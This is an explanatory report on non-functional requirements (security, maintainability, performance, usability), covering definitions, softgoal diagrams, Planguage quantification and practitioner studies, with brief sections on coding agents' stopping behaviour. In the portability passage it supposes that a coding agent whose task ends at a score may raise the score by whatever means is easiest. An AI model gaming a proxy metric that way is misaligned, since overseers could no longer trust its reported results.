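# Non-functional requirements: software qualities that have no natural point of completion

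## What functional and non-functional requirements are, and what it means to finish one

A requirement is a capability or property that a piece of software must have. Software engineers sort requirements into two groups. A functional requirement specifies what the system must do in response to a given input. A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system must do its work, or puts a constraint on it. For an online shop, "when a customer enters a valid discount code, the total falls by the amount of the discount" is a functional requirement. Non-functional requirements for the same shop could be that the new total appears within half a second, that no stranger can read the customer's address, and that a programmer who joins next year can change the discount rules without breaking the tax calculation.

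A team can move on from the discount code once its tests pass, but there is no equivalent point at which it has finished dealing with the stranger or next year's programmer. The shop opens anyway, so at some point somebody decides, openly or by default, that the team has done enough about them.

### A term without an agreed definition

Definitions of functional requirements mostly agree, except on timing. In *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007), Glinz compared the definitions in use and found that some authors speak of functions ("what the product must do") and others of behaviour, meaning the inputs, the outputs and the relations between them. A deadline looks like a matter of behaviour, but most authors classify it as performance and so call it non-functional.

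Glinz found no consensus on what "non-functional requirement" means, although engineers had used the term for more than twenty years. Two of the thirteen sources in his table, both standards from the engineering association IEEE, do not define it. Davis (1993) uses it for the overall attributes of a system, such as portability, reliability and efficiency, and does not mention constraints. Kotonya and Sommerville (1998) include restrictions on the development process, such as rules about how the team must work, but one of the two IEEE standards, also from 1998, explicitly excludes them. Antón (1997) says non-functional requirements describe the "nonbehavioral aspects" of a system, while Ncube (2000) defines them as "the behavioral properties that the specified functions must have". Glinz considers Ncube's wording a bad typing error, but notes that it went unnoticed in a doctoral thesis.

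His own solution is to ask why somebody stated the requirement and check the possible answers in a fixed order. If the reason was to specify some behaviour, data, input or reaction, the requirement is functional. If not, and the reason was to limit time, speed, volume or throughput, it is a performance requirement. If the reason was instead to secure a specific quality, such as reliability or maintainability, it is a specific quality requirement. Any other restriction on the solution is a constraint. He calls performance requirements and specific quality requirements "attributes", and defines a non-functional requirement as an attribute of, or a constraint on, a system. This report uses that definition from here on.

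The fixed order replaces a popular rule of thumb, that functional requirements concern *what* a system does and non-functional ones *how* it behaves. Glinz gives a counterexample from particle physics. If a physicist is asked what a detector's software has to do, one of the first answers will be that it must cope with the volume of data. This is a performance requirement, even though it answers a "what" question.

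Eighteen years later, the definition has changed very little. Glinz's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (2025), written for the board that certifies requirements engineering practitioners, defines a non-functional requirement as a quality requirement or a constraint, and now counts performance as a quality requirement. *Automated Non-Functional Requirements Generation in Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2025) also combines quality-related attributes with constraints. Usage still varies. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a systematic review, describes non-functional requirements as those that specify how a system should perform its functions, which is close to the rule of thumb that Glinz rejected.

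### Nine characteristics, four qualities

A quality, in the sense used here, is the property that a non-functional requirement is about. The word does not imply excellence. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25010, catalogues such properties for software and related products, and ISO (2023) gives nine top-level characteristics in the current edition. In the summary on arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* page, arc42 being a project on software architecture, they come to roughly this:

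- Functional suitability: the functions meet the needs of the users.
- Performance efficiency: the product performs well for the resources it uses.
- Compatibility: it can exchange information with other products and share an environment with them.
- Interaction capability: its intended users can operate it to reach their goals (formerly usability).
- Reliability: it performs its functions for a specified period under specified conditions.
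- Security: it protects data and gives each person or system only the access that fits their authorisation.
- Maintainability: its maintainers can modify it effectively and efficiently.
- Flexibility: people can adapt it to other hardware, software or conditions of use (formerly portability).
- Safety: it avoids harm to people, property and the environment (new in this edition).

The first entry is function itself, so the standard treats working correctly as one characteristic among nine. A product has performance efficiency if it works "within specified time and throughput parameters", and it is learnable if specified users can learn specified functions "within a specified amount of time". ISO lists drawing up acceptance criteria among the uses of the model, but while the standard gives a project a good list of qualities to consider, it leaves the amounts to the people who write the requirement.

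Of the eight characteristics other than function, this reference covers four: security, maintainability, performance and usability. The first three are included because studies have measured them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving code written by language models, and compares them on correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security. It leaves out characteristics such as compatibility and reliability because researchers can rarely measure them on tasks the size of one function or one code repository. Usability has less evidence of this kind, but is included because it depends on people, who are not part of the code. The older name "usability" also fits better here because in the ISO standards it now refers to the outcome of use, meaning whether particular people in a particular setting get their tasks done effectively, efficiently and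 with satisfaction.

This selection leaves out safety and reliability, which raise many of the same difficulties and would take priority in a pacemaker or a train.

### How projects declare work finished

In current practice, teams mostly use two devices to decide when a requirement is finished. The first is the acceptance test, which Agile Alliance describes as a formal description of the software's behaviour, usually an example or a usage scenario. The software generally either passes or fails. The test serves as a kind of contract in which the customer and developer agree that a product that passes is adequate, though either may refine the tests or suggest new ones.

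The definition of done comes from Scrum, a method in which a team delivers its work in fixed periods of a month or less. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) defines it as a formal description of the state of the product when it meets the required quality measures. The team may not release an item that falls short or present it at the review that ends the period. The item goes back on the list of future work.

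In principle, acceptance tests and the definition of done can both cover qualities. Glinz's glossary defines an acceptance test as one that assesses whether a system satisfies its requirements, without restricting these to functional requirements. In practice the term has narrowed, and Agile Alliance reports that people use "functional test" and "acceptance test" more or less interchangeably. The definition of done explicitly refers to quality measures, but the guide does not supply any, so the organisation or the team must choose them. If a team chooses "all tests pass", its definition of done in effect checks only functionality.

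Part of the explanation is how requirements are satisfied. Glinz's earlier paper, *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements*, separates hard requirements, which a system either meets or doesn't, from soft ones, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Glinz plots the value of a solution against the effort put into it. For a hard requirement, the curve is a step, because the work has no value until the requirement is met and full value from then on. For a soft requirement, the curve is a stretched S that keeps rising. Since the S has no point that shows developers where to stop, Glinz recommends that people choose two points on it themselves, a planned degree of satisfaction and a minimum acceptable one.

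Functional and non-functional requirements can each be hard or soft, although Glinz notes that customers tend to think of functional requirements as hard and non-functional ones as soft. He gives counterexamples to both beliefs. Response time on a screen is usually soft, but in a real-time system it can be hard. "The system shall monitor all essential events" concerns a function, but it is soft because a system can satisfy it more or less well, depending on which events count as essential.

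A requirement can be hard, meaning that it is either met or not, and still have no point at which a developer can call it finished. "No unauthorised person can ever read the customer's address" is a hard requirement because a single leak breaks it, but no developer can know that they have met it.

### What a completion condition needs

A completion condition is a check that someone can run on the delivered work and whose passing ends the task. A functional check is the commonest sort: a set of tests that compare the program's outputs with the expected ones. Which requirements allow a completion condition? The following three-part test is this reference's own analysis and comes from none of the standards or papers above. A requirement has a true completion condition if:

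1. someone can decide it from the delivered work;
2. a finite amount of evidence settles it;
3. it stays settled afterwards.

The first part rules out requirements whose evidence does not yet exist at delivery. Whether next year's programmer can change the discount rules safely depends on the programmer and the change as well as the code. An inspector can look at the code today and make a forecast that may be good enough to act on, but the forecast does not establish whether the programmer will succeed.

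The second part concerns claims about every member of a very large or open-ended set. Twelve observations can confirm that twelve particular inputs give the expected outputs, but even a million failed attacks cannot confirm that no input gives an unauthorized user access. A single successful attack would refute that claim. Formal verification partly solves this problem by proving mathematically that a program conforms to a formal specification. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but it covers only what the specification mentions, so an attacker may still exploit something the specification omits.

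A requirement fails the third part when the verdict can change even though nobody has touched the code. A page that loads in half a second for a hundred customers may take five seconds for ten thousand. Editing the code is a different case. The old verdict no longer holds after an edit, but for a functional check this is a minor nuisance, because the programmer can run the tests again. Edits do sometimes break working code. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured what coding agents (language models that read, edit and run code in several steps) do after they have first produced a correct fix. In its core settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in each solved run came after that point, and the later edits sometimes broke the fix.

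### A password reset

Take a small feature. A user who has forgotten a password asks for a reset, receives a link by email and sets a new password. The team agrees on five cases:

- For a registered address, the system sends one message with a link.
- A link less than 30 minutes old lets the user set a new password, after which the old one no longer works.
- An older link does nothing.
- A link that the user has already used does nothing.
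- For an unregistered address, the system sends no message and shows the same page as for a registered one.

This functional check meets all three parts of the test. A programmer can run it on the delivered code alone, with a simulated mail server and a simulated clock. Five observations are enough to decide the result. And the same version of the code, under the same simulated conditions, will pass next month as it passed today. When the five tests pass, the team has finished the feature, but only for the listed cases. The tests don't cover a user who asks for two links and then clicks on the first, for example. The team has to notice that gap, decide what ought to happen and write a sixth test. Functional requirements can be incomplete too, but once somebody has named the missing case, a new test can settle it as firmly as the others.

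Three of the five cases are there for security: the expiry, the single use and the identical page. In these, the team has turned part of a quality into behaviour it can test, which fits Glinz's argument that the wording of a requirement decides how people can check it. But all five tests would still pass if an attacker could guess the links because the program generates them predictably, or could learn which addresses have accounts because the system takes slightly longer to answer for those. They would also pass if a programmer had written the 30-minute limit into four separate files, so that whoever changes it later will miss one. The same is true if the mail arrives after 40 minutes on a busy day, or looks so much like a fraud that users delete it.

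### Bounded AI tasks

A human programmer who builds the reset may notice the four files and tidy them up without being told to. Whether an AI system would do the same is less clear, because people usually give it the work as a bounded AI task, meaning one with a limited scope, time and budget, and a condition that ends it. In the *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) experiments, a coding agent's run ended when the agent declared the task complete, handed it to a human, or hit a limit, such as 80 steps. The study used a successful run of the project's existing tests as a stand-in for verification, with the warning that such a run does not establish that the tests expose the defect in question. Even the functional part of the stopping condition is therefore weaker than in the password example, where the team wrote its tests for the feature.

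Current agents tend to keep working after a test first passes. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) ran an agent on 115 new tasks with an instruction to submit as soon as its fix worked and the relevant tests passed. Cost fell by only 8.4%, short of the 10% that the experimenters had set in advance as the threshold for success. They also asked the agent, when one of its own tests first passed, whether it would submit now. It agreed in 6–7% of 439 cases. When it chose to continue, its fix already passed the tests hidden from the agent in 61–72% of cases. A simple external rule that ended the run after counting passing tests saved 36% on top of the instruction.

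Although agents have time left after the first correct fix, they probably spend little of it improving non-functional qualities. *Termination Lag* found that the extra steps go mostly to verification and exploration, which suggests that agents keep checking the same fix and do little redesign. Both studies also judge a fix by whether it is correct, so an agent that spent ten more steps making the code readable would be recorded as stopping late. An operator who pays for each step has a reason to install the external rule. Under that rule, the functional check, already the nominal completion condition, would actually end the work.

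An AI system that stops when its checks pass might leave non-functional qualities unfinished. This would matter a lot for designs that build large capabilities out of tasks with clear ends, such as Eric Drexler's proposal of AI services. Kadam's review starts from the observation that a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, slow or open to attack, but that observation doesn't explain why. People may have left these qualities out of the checks, in which case better checks would fix much of the problem. Or some qualities may be unable to satisfy the three-part test at all. Better checks would then provide a more sensible stopping point, but people would still have to choose it.

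## Two ways to specify a quality: softgoals and numerical targets

Engineers have two main ways to choose a stopping point for a quality. They can state the goal in words, such as "accounts are secure", list the design decisions that help or harm it, and have a developer judge the balance. Or they can set a numerical target and measure whether the system meets it. Requirements engineers disagree about whether every quality can be given such a target. If every quality can, then one without an end point is a requirement that someone has written badly.

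### Good enough instead of best

Mylopoulos, Chung and Nixon published the NFR (non-functional requirement) Framework in 1992. They treat each quality as a softgoal, a goal with no clear-cut criterion of success. Developers consider a softgoal "satisficed" when there is enough evidence for it and little against it.

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting a solution that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. He argued that designers have to decide with incomplete information, a condition he called bounded rationality. *On Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering* (Chung and Leite, 2009) gives two reasons for treating qualities this way. The first is that it is very hard to define a quality completely without naming another quality, which then needs a definition too. The second is that nobody has the time, staff and money to list every possible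 design and pick the best. Satisficing allows a developer to stop before reaching the best solution, but it doesn't determine when to stop.

### Secure accounts against fast accounts

*The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos's book on the method, uses a system for managing credit-card accounts as its example. The developer begins with two softgoals: to keep customer accounts secure and to handle them with good performance.

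Each softgoal has a type (such as security or performance) and a topic (such as accounts), and the developer can split it by either. Splitting by type divides security into integrity, confidentiality and availability, and integrity into completeness and accuracy. Performance divides into response time and storage space. Splitting performance by topic would give one softgoal for gold accounts and another for regular ones. The splits are AND links, so a parent softgoal needs all its parts. The developer also marks accuracy as a priority and attaches the reason, "Accuracy is vital", to the diagram as a claim.

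A programmer can't build "response time" directly, so the next step is to add design options. Indexing the accounts and storing them uncompressed would both speed up responses. For confidentiality, the developer proposes to allow only authorised access, which requires identifying users, authenticating them, and validating each access against eligibility rules. Authentication can use a PIN, a comparison of signatures, or additional identification. Any one of these is enough, so the link is an OR link.

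The developer then uses a catalogue of known interactions to mark how each option affects the softgoals, including those it was not meant for. Uncompressed data is quicker to process but takes up more space. Validation helps accuracy because it keeps out forgers, but the extra checks slow the response. Additional identification makes access less user-friendly, an effect the developer added to the diagram only after comparing this option with the catalogue. The example uses plain plus and minus signs, while the full method also grades them. As Chung and Leite explain, MAKE and BREAK express confidence that one softgoal fully satisfices or denies another, while HELP and HURT express confidence that it does so partially.

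The developer then accepts signature comparison, user identification, validation, indexing and uncompressed storage, rejects additional identification, and leaves the PIN undecided. Labels spread upwards from these choices. A positive link passes an option's label to its parent, while a negative link inverts the label, so accepting the option denies the parent and rejecting it leaves the parent at least somewhat satisficed.

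Most of the results follow mechanically, but the developer has to judge response time. Indexing and uncompressed storage count towards labelling it "satisficed", while validation counts towards "denied". The developer may choose either label or something in between. Here the developer chooses "satisficed", relying on a second claim, "Optimized validation will not hurt response time much". The example contains no measurement to support that claim.

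| Softgoal | Final label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Satisficed | All three parts of authorised access are in place |
| Accuracy | Satisficed | Validation keeps out forgers |
| User-friendly access | Satisficed | The developer rejected additional identification |
| Response time | Satisficed | The developer's judgement on conflicting evidence |
| Storage space | Denied | Uncompressed data takes more room |
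| Integrity | Open | Accuracy has a label but completeness has none |
| Security | Open | Integrity and availability have no label |
| Performance | Open | Response time is satisficed but space is denied |

The developer set out to achieve secure accounts and good performance, but neither has a label at the end. *The NFR Framework in Action* explains the open entries only in general terms, saying that some need further refinement, more information or the resolution of a conflict. The specific reasons in the last three rows come from reading the diagram. Performance is the oddest case because, if its AND link works like the one for authorised access, where the whole fails if one part is missing, the denial of space should deny performance too.

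A developer who dislikes this outcome can override any label at any time, whether a person or the procedure assigned it, and can change the type of any link. Two developers could therefore run the procedure on the same design and finish with different labels. The procedure cannot serve as a completion condition because its result on the delivered work depends on who runs it.

Settling one quality can also reopen another. Suppose the developer returns to the design to save storage space and rejects the uncompressed format. By the inversion rule, space becomes somewhat satisficed. But the format, which had counted in favour of response time, now counts against it, as validation already did. Only indexing still counts in favour, and the claim about optimised validation answers only one of the two objections. Changes outside the design can also reopen a quality. If daily sales rise sharply, priorities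 may change, and the developer may have to choose different options.

The method records why the team accepted each option and what it gave up, which helps whoever has to revisit the decision. The worked example shows how the method operates, but it comes from the method's inventors and doesn't test whether projects that use the method build better systems. The inventors also don't claim that large diagrams are easy to handle.

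### Numbers inside the diagram

Measurement could have settled the conflict over response time. In *Quantifying Non-Functional Requirements*, Hill and Wang add numbers to a softgoal diagram for an internet telephone service that must also be secure. People start to talk over each other when the delay in speech exceeds about 150 milliseconds. In their example, the average one-way delay on the internet is 75 milliseconds. On the chosen hardware, encrypting the call adds 2 milliseconds and authenticating it by digital signature adds 36. The total of 113 milliseconds is under the limit, so the delay softgoal is satisficed without anyone having to weigh one claim against another.

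The same diagram has a softgoal for confidentiality. Hill and Wang label it satisficed on the assumption that the encryption and signature methods reach the required level of security. They calculated how many milliseconds security adds but had no figure for how much security the service gains, and they list representing security numerically as future work.

### Scales, fit criteria and scenarios

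Tom Gilb, who has written on quantified requirements since the 1980s, would begin with the numbers. In Planguage, his specification language, which Gilb (2005), in *How to Quantify Quality*, describes, a requirement for a quality has these main parts:

- The scale defines what people will measure and in what unit.
- The meter is a practical method of measuring on that scale. One scale can have several meters.
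- The levels are points on the scale. *Past* records an earlier value, *Fail* marks an unacceptable one, and *Goal* and *Wish* are targets.
- Qualifiers state the people, places, times or events to which a level applies.

Gilb's scale for "ease of access" is how quickly a given type of employee, with a given amount of experience, gets a given type of client up and running. For a broad quality such as usability, he suggests listing 5 to 15 aspects and giving each important one its own scale. This is similar to splitting softgoals, except that every branch ends in a number.

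Writers use the level names somewhat differently. Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage* treats the goal as the minimum acceptable level and adds a "stretch" level above it. *QUANTeer sample*, a guide to quantifying values in the same style, calls the worst acceptable level "tolerable". There, a goal is a commitment that people have already found practical and affordable, and a wish is only what a stakeholder would like. Its tolerable and goal levels correspond to the minimum and planned degrees of satisfaction that Glinz recommends for a soft requirement.

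Modern Analyst also gives an example of a dispute that the definitions prevent. A requirement for producing reports fails if more than 5% of them take more than 8 seconds. If nobody has defined how to measure that time, the user may measure until the complete report appears while the developer measures only until the display begins, and each can honestly claim to be right.

Robertson and Robertson (2012), in *Mastering the Requirements Process*, use a simpler device from their Volere method, the fit criterion. This is a measurement attached to a requirement so that a tester can decide whether a solution meets the requirement exactly. Their chapter *Fit Criteria and Rationale* gives the example of a rope "of a suitable size", a requirement that becomes testable once it specifies a diameter of 2 centimetres and a length of 2 metres.

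The Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, developed the quality attribute scenario, which has six parts: the source of a stimulus, the stimulus, the environment, the artifact affected, the response and the response measure. For the online shop, a customer (source) places an order (stimulus) during a sale (environment), and the checkout (artifact) confirms it (response) within two seconds (response measure). arc42's *specify quality requirements* recommends writing requirements so that a team knows "what is good enough", and warns that even "available 7x24h 99%" is too loose because it lacks a measurement window. A 99% target measured over a year permits a single outage of more than three and a half days, while one measured over each day permits only about 14 minutes of downtime a day. Operators of online services call such targets service-level objectives.

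### The password reset in numbers

"The password reset must be secure and quick" can be rewritten in Planguage. The figures are invented for this illustration.

Quick delivery:

- Scale: seconds from the user's request to the arrival of the message in the user's mailbox.
- Meter: one request every ten minutes for a week, rotating among test accounts at three mail providers.
- Goal: at most 60 seconds for 95% of requests.
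- Fail: more than 300 seconds for over 1% of requests.

Unguessable links:

- Scale: the probability that an attacker who tries 1,000 links a second for a year hits a valid one, if 1,000 links are valid at any moment.
- Meter: calculation from the length of the random code in each link.
- Goal: below one in a billion.
- Fail: above one in a million.

A designer can use the second set to choose between designs. If the attacker makes *g* guesses, *n* links are valid and the code has *b* random bits, the probability of guessing a valid link is roughly *g* × *n* / 2^*b*. A year at 1,000 guesses a second gives about 3.2 × 10^10 guesses. A 64-bit code then gives a probability of about 1.7 in a million, which fails, while a 128-bit code gives about 1 in 10^25, which passes.

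But this narrows "secure" to "unguessable", and the calculation assumes that the program generates its codes at random. It also leaves out an attacker who can read the user's mail. The number of accounts that thieves take over through the reset each year would be closer to the shop's actual concern, but the team can only start counting those after release. For this quality, the team has to choose between a scale it can apply at delivery and one that measures the harm directly.

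### How the wording decides the check

Glinz makes a more general point about rewriting of this kind. In his view, how people can verify a requirement depends on its representation, meaning the form in which somebody wrote it down, and not on whether it concerns a function or a quality. Glinz words one concern about customer data in three ways:

1. The system shall prevent any unauthorised access to the customer data.
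2. The probability that an unauthorised person gets at the customer data shall be smaller than 10^-5, or one in 100,000.
3. The database shall grant access only to users whom a user name and password have authorised.

All three are about security, but the third describes a function. Glinz matches each form of requirement with a type of verification:

| Representation | Verification |
|---|---|
| Operational | Review, test or formal verification |
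| Quantitative | Measurement, at least on a scale that allows ranking |
| Qualitative | No direct verification; stakeholders judge the running system, or developers use prototypes, refined goals or derived measures |
| Declarative | Review |

The third wording is operational, and a tester can check it much like any other function. However, it leaves out part of the original concern, because a database that admits a thief with a stolen password still complies with it. The first wording reads most naturally as qualitative. It covers this case but cannot be checked directly.

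The second wording is more precise and seems to combine full coverage with a definite check, but the probability is hard to measure and the wording includes no method for doing so. To show with 95% confidence that a probability is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent attempts without a success. That may be feasible with an automated attack, but attackers are not a random sample, and the requirement doesn't specify whose attempts count.

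### A region in a space of values

In *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (2014), Li, Horkoff and colleagues, including softgoal co-inventor Mylopoulos, try to express both vague and numerical requirements in one notation. Like Glinz, they point out that functional requirements can be soft too. For example, "Upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting" doesn't specify whether people can request a weekend meeting.

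In their account, a quality is a mapping that assigns a subject, such as a file search, a value in a space of possible values, such as lengths of time. A quality requirement restricts that value to a certain region of the space. They write this as Q(SubjT) : QRG, which means that for every individual *x* of the subject type SubjT, the value Q(*x*) lies in the region QRG. The region can be vague, as in "Processing time (file search) : acceptable", or measurable, as in "Processing time (file search) : ≤ 8 sec.", which anyone can check with a clock. The space can have more than one dimension. Usability has six in the ISO edition they use, and only three may matter to a given project.

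Three operators deal with requirements that are too strict or too subjective to satisfy as written:

- Universality relaxes "always". A website that must be available around the clock becomes one that is available for 99.5% of the time units in a year.
- Gradability relaxes the border of the region. If the limit is 5 seconds, the operator can state whether 5.7 will do.
- Agreement deals with taste. "The interface shall be appealing" becomes a requirement that 80% of a named group of users find it appealing.

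Li and colleagues applied the scheme to 370 requirements labelled non-functional in 15 software projects. They divided these into 481 statements and tagged 333 as measurable, 143 as vague and 86 as impossible to satisfy in practice, usually because of words like "all" or "any". Some statements received more than one tag. Only 16 already specified a level of agreement, although another 20 or so were plainly subjective. This counts in Gilb's favour, because a more careful writer could have removed much of the vagueness. The dataset can't show whether the numbers used instead would have been good targets.

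The notation doesn't define the border of the region either. To find a limit for "easy to learn", Li and colleagues suggest collecting the learning times of comparable systems and taking a typical value, such as the average. This is sensible, but the result depends on the choice of systems.

### Can every quality have a number?

Gilb writes that for a critical requirement "you can always find a useful way to quantify the notion of 'going right'". He separates quantification from measurement, so he doesn't accept difficulty in measuring a quality as a reason to leave out the number. For example, he counts a demand to reach the moon within nine picoseconds as clear, even though nobody could fulfil it. On this view, if a team can't say when its software is maintainable enough, the requirement was poorly specified.

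The method has been applied even to how moving a piece of music is. The slides of *Quantifying Quality* (2013) include a Planguage scale that measures this as the percentage of given listeners, in given surroundings, who report a given emotion at a given strength. The goal for one hip-hop release is 50%, plus or minus 20, followed by a question mark. Chalmers' *Adaptation based on Tom Gilb's list* states the principle behind such attempts as "Bad numbers beat good words". People can see what is wrong with a poor number and improve it.

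Glinz (2008), in *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements*, agrees that leaving a requirement vague also causes problems. Suppose a customer asks for "a highly available system". If the customer means day and night but the developers understand "23 hours per working day", they will deliver too little. If the customer needs the system only during office hours but the developers build it to run day and night, they will spend too much. In either case, the two sides may disagree about whether the system meets the requirement and have no criterion for settling the dispute.

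arc42's *sei quality model* reports that the textbook by Bass, Clements and Kazman of the Software Engineering Institute defines a quality attribute as a "measurable or testable property of a system". Under this definition, a property that nobody can measure or test is not a quality attribute. That would settle the argument, but it doesn't help a customer who wants maintainable software.

Gilb states in his definition of quality, which Methods & Tools reproduces, that quality can never be perfect in the real world and that the resources it needs tend towards infinity as it approaches perfection. So both sides accept that a quality has no natural end, but they differ over how much a chosen number achieves.

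One objection to Gilb's case is that stakeholders have to negotiate the threshold, the number at which a quality counts as sufficient. Performance has agreed measures, such as time and volume, but Glinz finds none for other qualities, so stakeholders must also agree on how to measure those. The objection is correct, but it only slightly weakens Gilb's case. People also negotiate speed limits and building codes, and officials can still apply them. A team can end a task at a negotiated threshold, provided that everyone remembers the threshold marks an agreement and not the point at which the quality is complete.

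The more serious objection is that the measure is often a proxy for a quality nobody can measure directly. Glinz takes "the system shall be user friendly" as his example. Under ISO/IEC 9126, the older standard on software quality, a team that fully quantified this requirement would have to agree on target values for 28 measures and later compute them all. Even these may omit an important measure, such as the share of attempts that fail or are abandoned on a website where untrained customers track their orders. If the team saves money by choosing only a few measures, it may neglect the others so badly that the system ends up less usable than if nobody had quantified anything.

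Glinz measures portability as 1 − E_port / E_new, where E_port is the average effort of moving the system to a new platform and E_new is the average effort of building it again from scratch. A team could demand at least 0.8, meaning that a move takes no more than a fifth of the effort of a rebuild. To verify this directly, the team would have to both move the system and rebuild it, so in practice it uses proxies. Glinz warns against assuming that proxies rise and fall with the quality itself. A team or a coding agent whose task ends at a given score also has a reason to raise the score by whatever means is easiest.

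Gilb's answer is to treat the first scale as a draft and improve it with feedback from colleagues and field tests. This works well for a product that its makers revise for years. It helps less when the task ends as soon as the number is reached, because the feedback that would expose a bad scale arrives later. The measurement can also still depend on judgement. In Gilb's worked example, a scale for being environmentally friendly, the meter accepts "admitted intuitive guesses" alongside scientific data and opinion surveys, and one of the benchmarks is an intuitive guess. Gilb is right to label the guesses openly, but a number based on a guess doesn't settle much more than a developer's label on a softgoal.

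Glinz proposes quantifying a requirement only when the reduction in risk outweighs the effort. He tries this on an invented service whose volunteers drive elderly and disabled people to appointments. He turns "some weeks in advance" into 21 days and "immediate confirmation in most cases" into under 30 seconds in at least 90% of cases, because both take little effort to quantify. For "very simple and easy to use", he has selected passengers try a prototype instead of setting a number. He leaves a dispatcher's wish for something as simple as the current spreadsheet out of the document, since she and the system's architect already understand each other. Leaving it out depends heavily on the architect staying with the project.

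Gilb argues from experience that vague requirements lead to a loss of control, while Glinz points to the many successful products whose makers never fully quantified their qualities. Both observations can be true, but neither article compares projects that quantified their qualities with projects that didn't, so they don't show which practice works better.

The two accounts fit different qualities. Gilb's works best for performance, where the measure is direct and, as Glinz says, the only difficulty is persuading stakeholders to replace "fast" with a figure. A figure for a stated load provides an end point, so a team without one has a specification problem. Gilb's account also largely fits usability, since people can measure learning times, failure rates and levels of agreement before release by watching users at work. The proxy problem remains, however, because someone must still choose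 what to count.

Only 2 of the 66 security requirements in the dataset of Li and colleagues were purely about a quality. Fifty described functions, constraints on functions or a mixture of the two, such as rules about who may perform which action, and the remaining 14 combined one of these with a quality. Projects evidently write most of their security requirements in a form that testers can check, like Glinz's third wording. A softgoal more accurately describes whatever remains of "no unauthorised access", because the team collects evidence for and against it, and a newly discovered attack is evidence against.

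A scale for maintainability is easy to write. Li and colleagues give "time to modify" as the values for modifiability. The shop could require that a programmer new to the code be able to change the discount rules within a day without breaking the tax calculation, and Gilb is right that this is clearer than "maintainable". To check it at delivery, the shop would have to find such a programmer and have them make the change, which would be a fair test but would cover only one change by one person.

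## Why features get specified and rewarded while qualities do not

Few projects would write down a requirement like the one-day limit for changing the discount rules. In interview studies since 2003, practitioners have described projects that record few qualities, word them loosely and seldom check them. The cause may be habit, and if so, better wording and filing would help. But employers and trainers may also reward only the work they can check, and better wording alone would not change that.

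### What practitioners report

For *The Bad Conscience of Requirements Engineering*, Borg, Yong, Carlshamre and Sandahl interviewed practitioners at two Swedish software organisations in 2003. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández summarise the findings in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?* (2016). Qualities were hard to elicit because people concentrated on functions. Teams described them vaguely, gave them too little priority and sometimes ignored them. Most kinds were difficult to test properly, and testing took a long time or was impossible when they were not stated in measurable terms. Borg's thesis, *Contributions to management and validation of non-functional requirements*, which also draws on interviews at two large organisations, adds that an organisation's power structures strongly influence the quality of its software. In his teaching slides, Sandahl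 puts part of the blame on development processes organised around functions, which create a risk that teams will not prioritise or remember anything else.

A later interview study by Svensson and colleagues found that companies left qualities out of product planning. Projects therefore did not treat qualities as hard requirements, and teams dealt with them only in reaction to events.

In a 2012 study by Ameller and colleagues, based on 13 interviews, software architects often did not document non-functional requirements. Their documents were not always precise and usually stopped matching the system. Yet the architects claimed that their projects had mostly satisfied these requirements by the end, although they had validated only a few kinds. The sample is small, and the website Modeling Languages, where one of the researchers introduced the results, mentions a debate about how far they apply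 across software engineering. But this gap between what the architects believed and what they had checked is what one would expect when a quality has no completion condition, because people conclude that the quality is there if the project ends and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

The largest of these samples is the survey of 103 practitioners in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice* (Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández, 2016). Of the respondents, 93% had worked with requirements for more than three years, and 88% document quality requirements in their projects. All of those who follow a detailed plan do so, compared with 77% of those who use agile methods, which deliver software in short cycles. After documentation, projects treat functional and quality requirements differently, most of all in testing. One respondent wrote that qualities are "not clearly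 documented, not explicitly tested, but somehow considered". Another explained that testers can derive test cases from functional requirements quite easily but have no method for deriving them from quality requirements. A third said that teams plan functions in detail, while work on qualities is often unplanned.

The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, social networks and public mailing lists, including one on requirements engineering. Its subscribers probably care more about documentation than most, so 88% may well be too high for the whole industry.

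*A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Research on Quality Requirements* (2022) screened 530 papers and kept 84. It reports that quality requirements are poorly documented and quantified to varying degrees, and rates the evidence as weak. Mikroniek's *From taxonomy to intervention* (June 2026) described non-functional requirements as still problematic in systems engineering practice, though this is an engineer's argument, not a new count. The studies agree on the direction of the problem, but most rely on what people remember and choose to tell an interviewer.

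### Many "non-functional" requirements describe behaviour

For *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt and colleagues collected 11 specifications from five companies, covering finance, railways, traffic management and other fields. The specifications contained 1,841 requirements, of which the companies had labelled 346, or 19%, as non-functional or as belonging to some quality. The share ranged from 3% in one railway specification to 40% in another. The researchers removed 56 of the labelled requirements because they were out of scope or too vague, then split those that combined several demands, which left 530 single requirements to classify.

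The researchers classified each requirement by whether it described what the system does or how it must be represented, for instance in which programming language. Behaviour accounted for 74.7% of the requirements, with 51.5% describing behaviour visible from outside the system and 23.2% describing behaviour inside it. The other 25.3% concerned representation. The researchers conclude that testers could have written system tests for almost 51.5% of the requirements.

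Of the 530 requirements labelled "non-functional", 22.1% asked for a suitable function and would count as functional under any ordinary definition. If teams test requirements with that label less thoroughly, as the interview studies suggest, these functions miss proper testing because they were mislabelled. The researchers had also seen companies keep the two kinds of requirement in separate documents, which led to failed acceptance tests when an outside firm ran them.

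The four qualities treated here differ a good deal in how often they appear and in what form.

| Quality | Number out of 530 | What the requirements mostly describe |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 104 (19.6%) | Behaviour such as authentication, once references to standards are set aside |
| Usability | 68 (12.8%) | Behaviour at the interface, with a sizeable share about its look |
| Performance ("efficiency") | 58 (10.9%) | Times between events that an observer can see |
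| Maintainability | 24 (4.5%) | The internal structure of the system |

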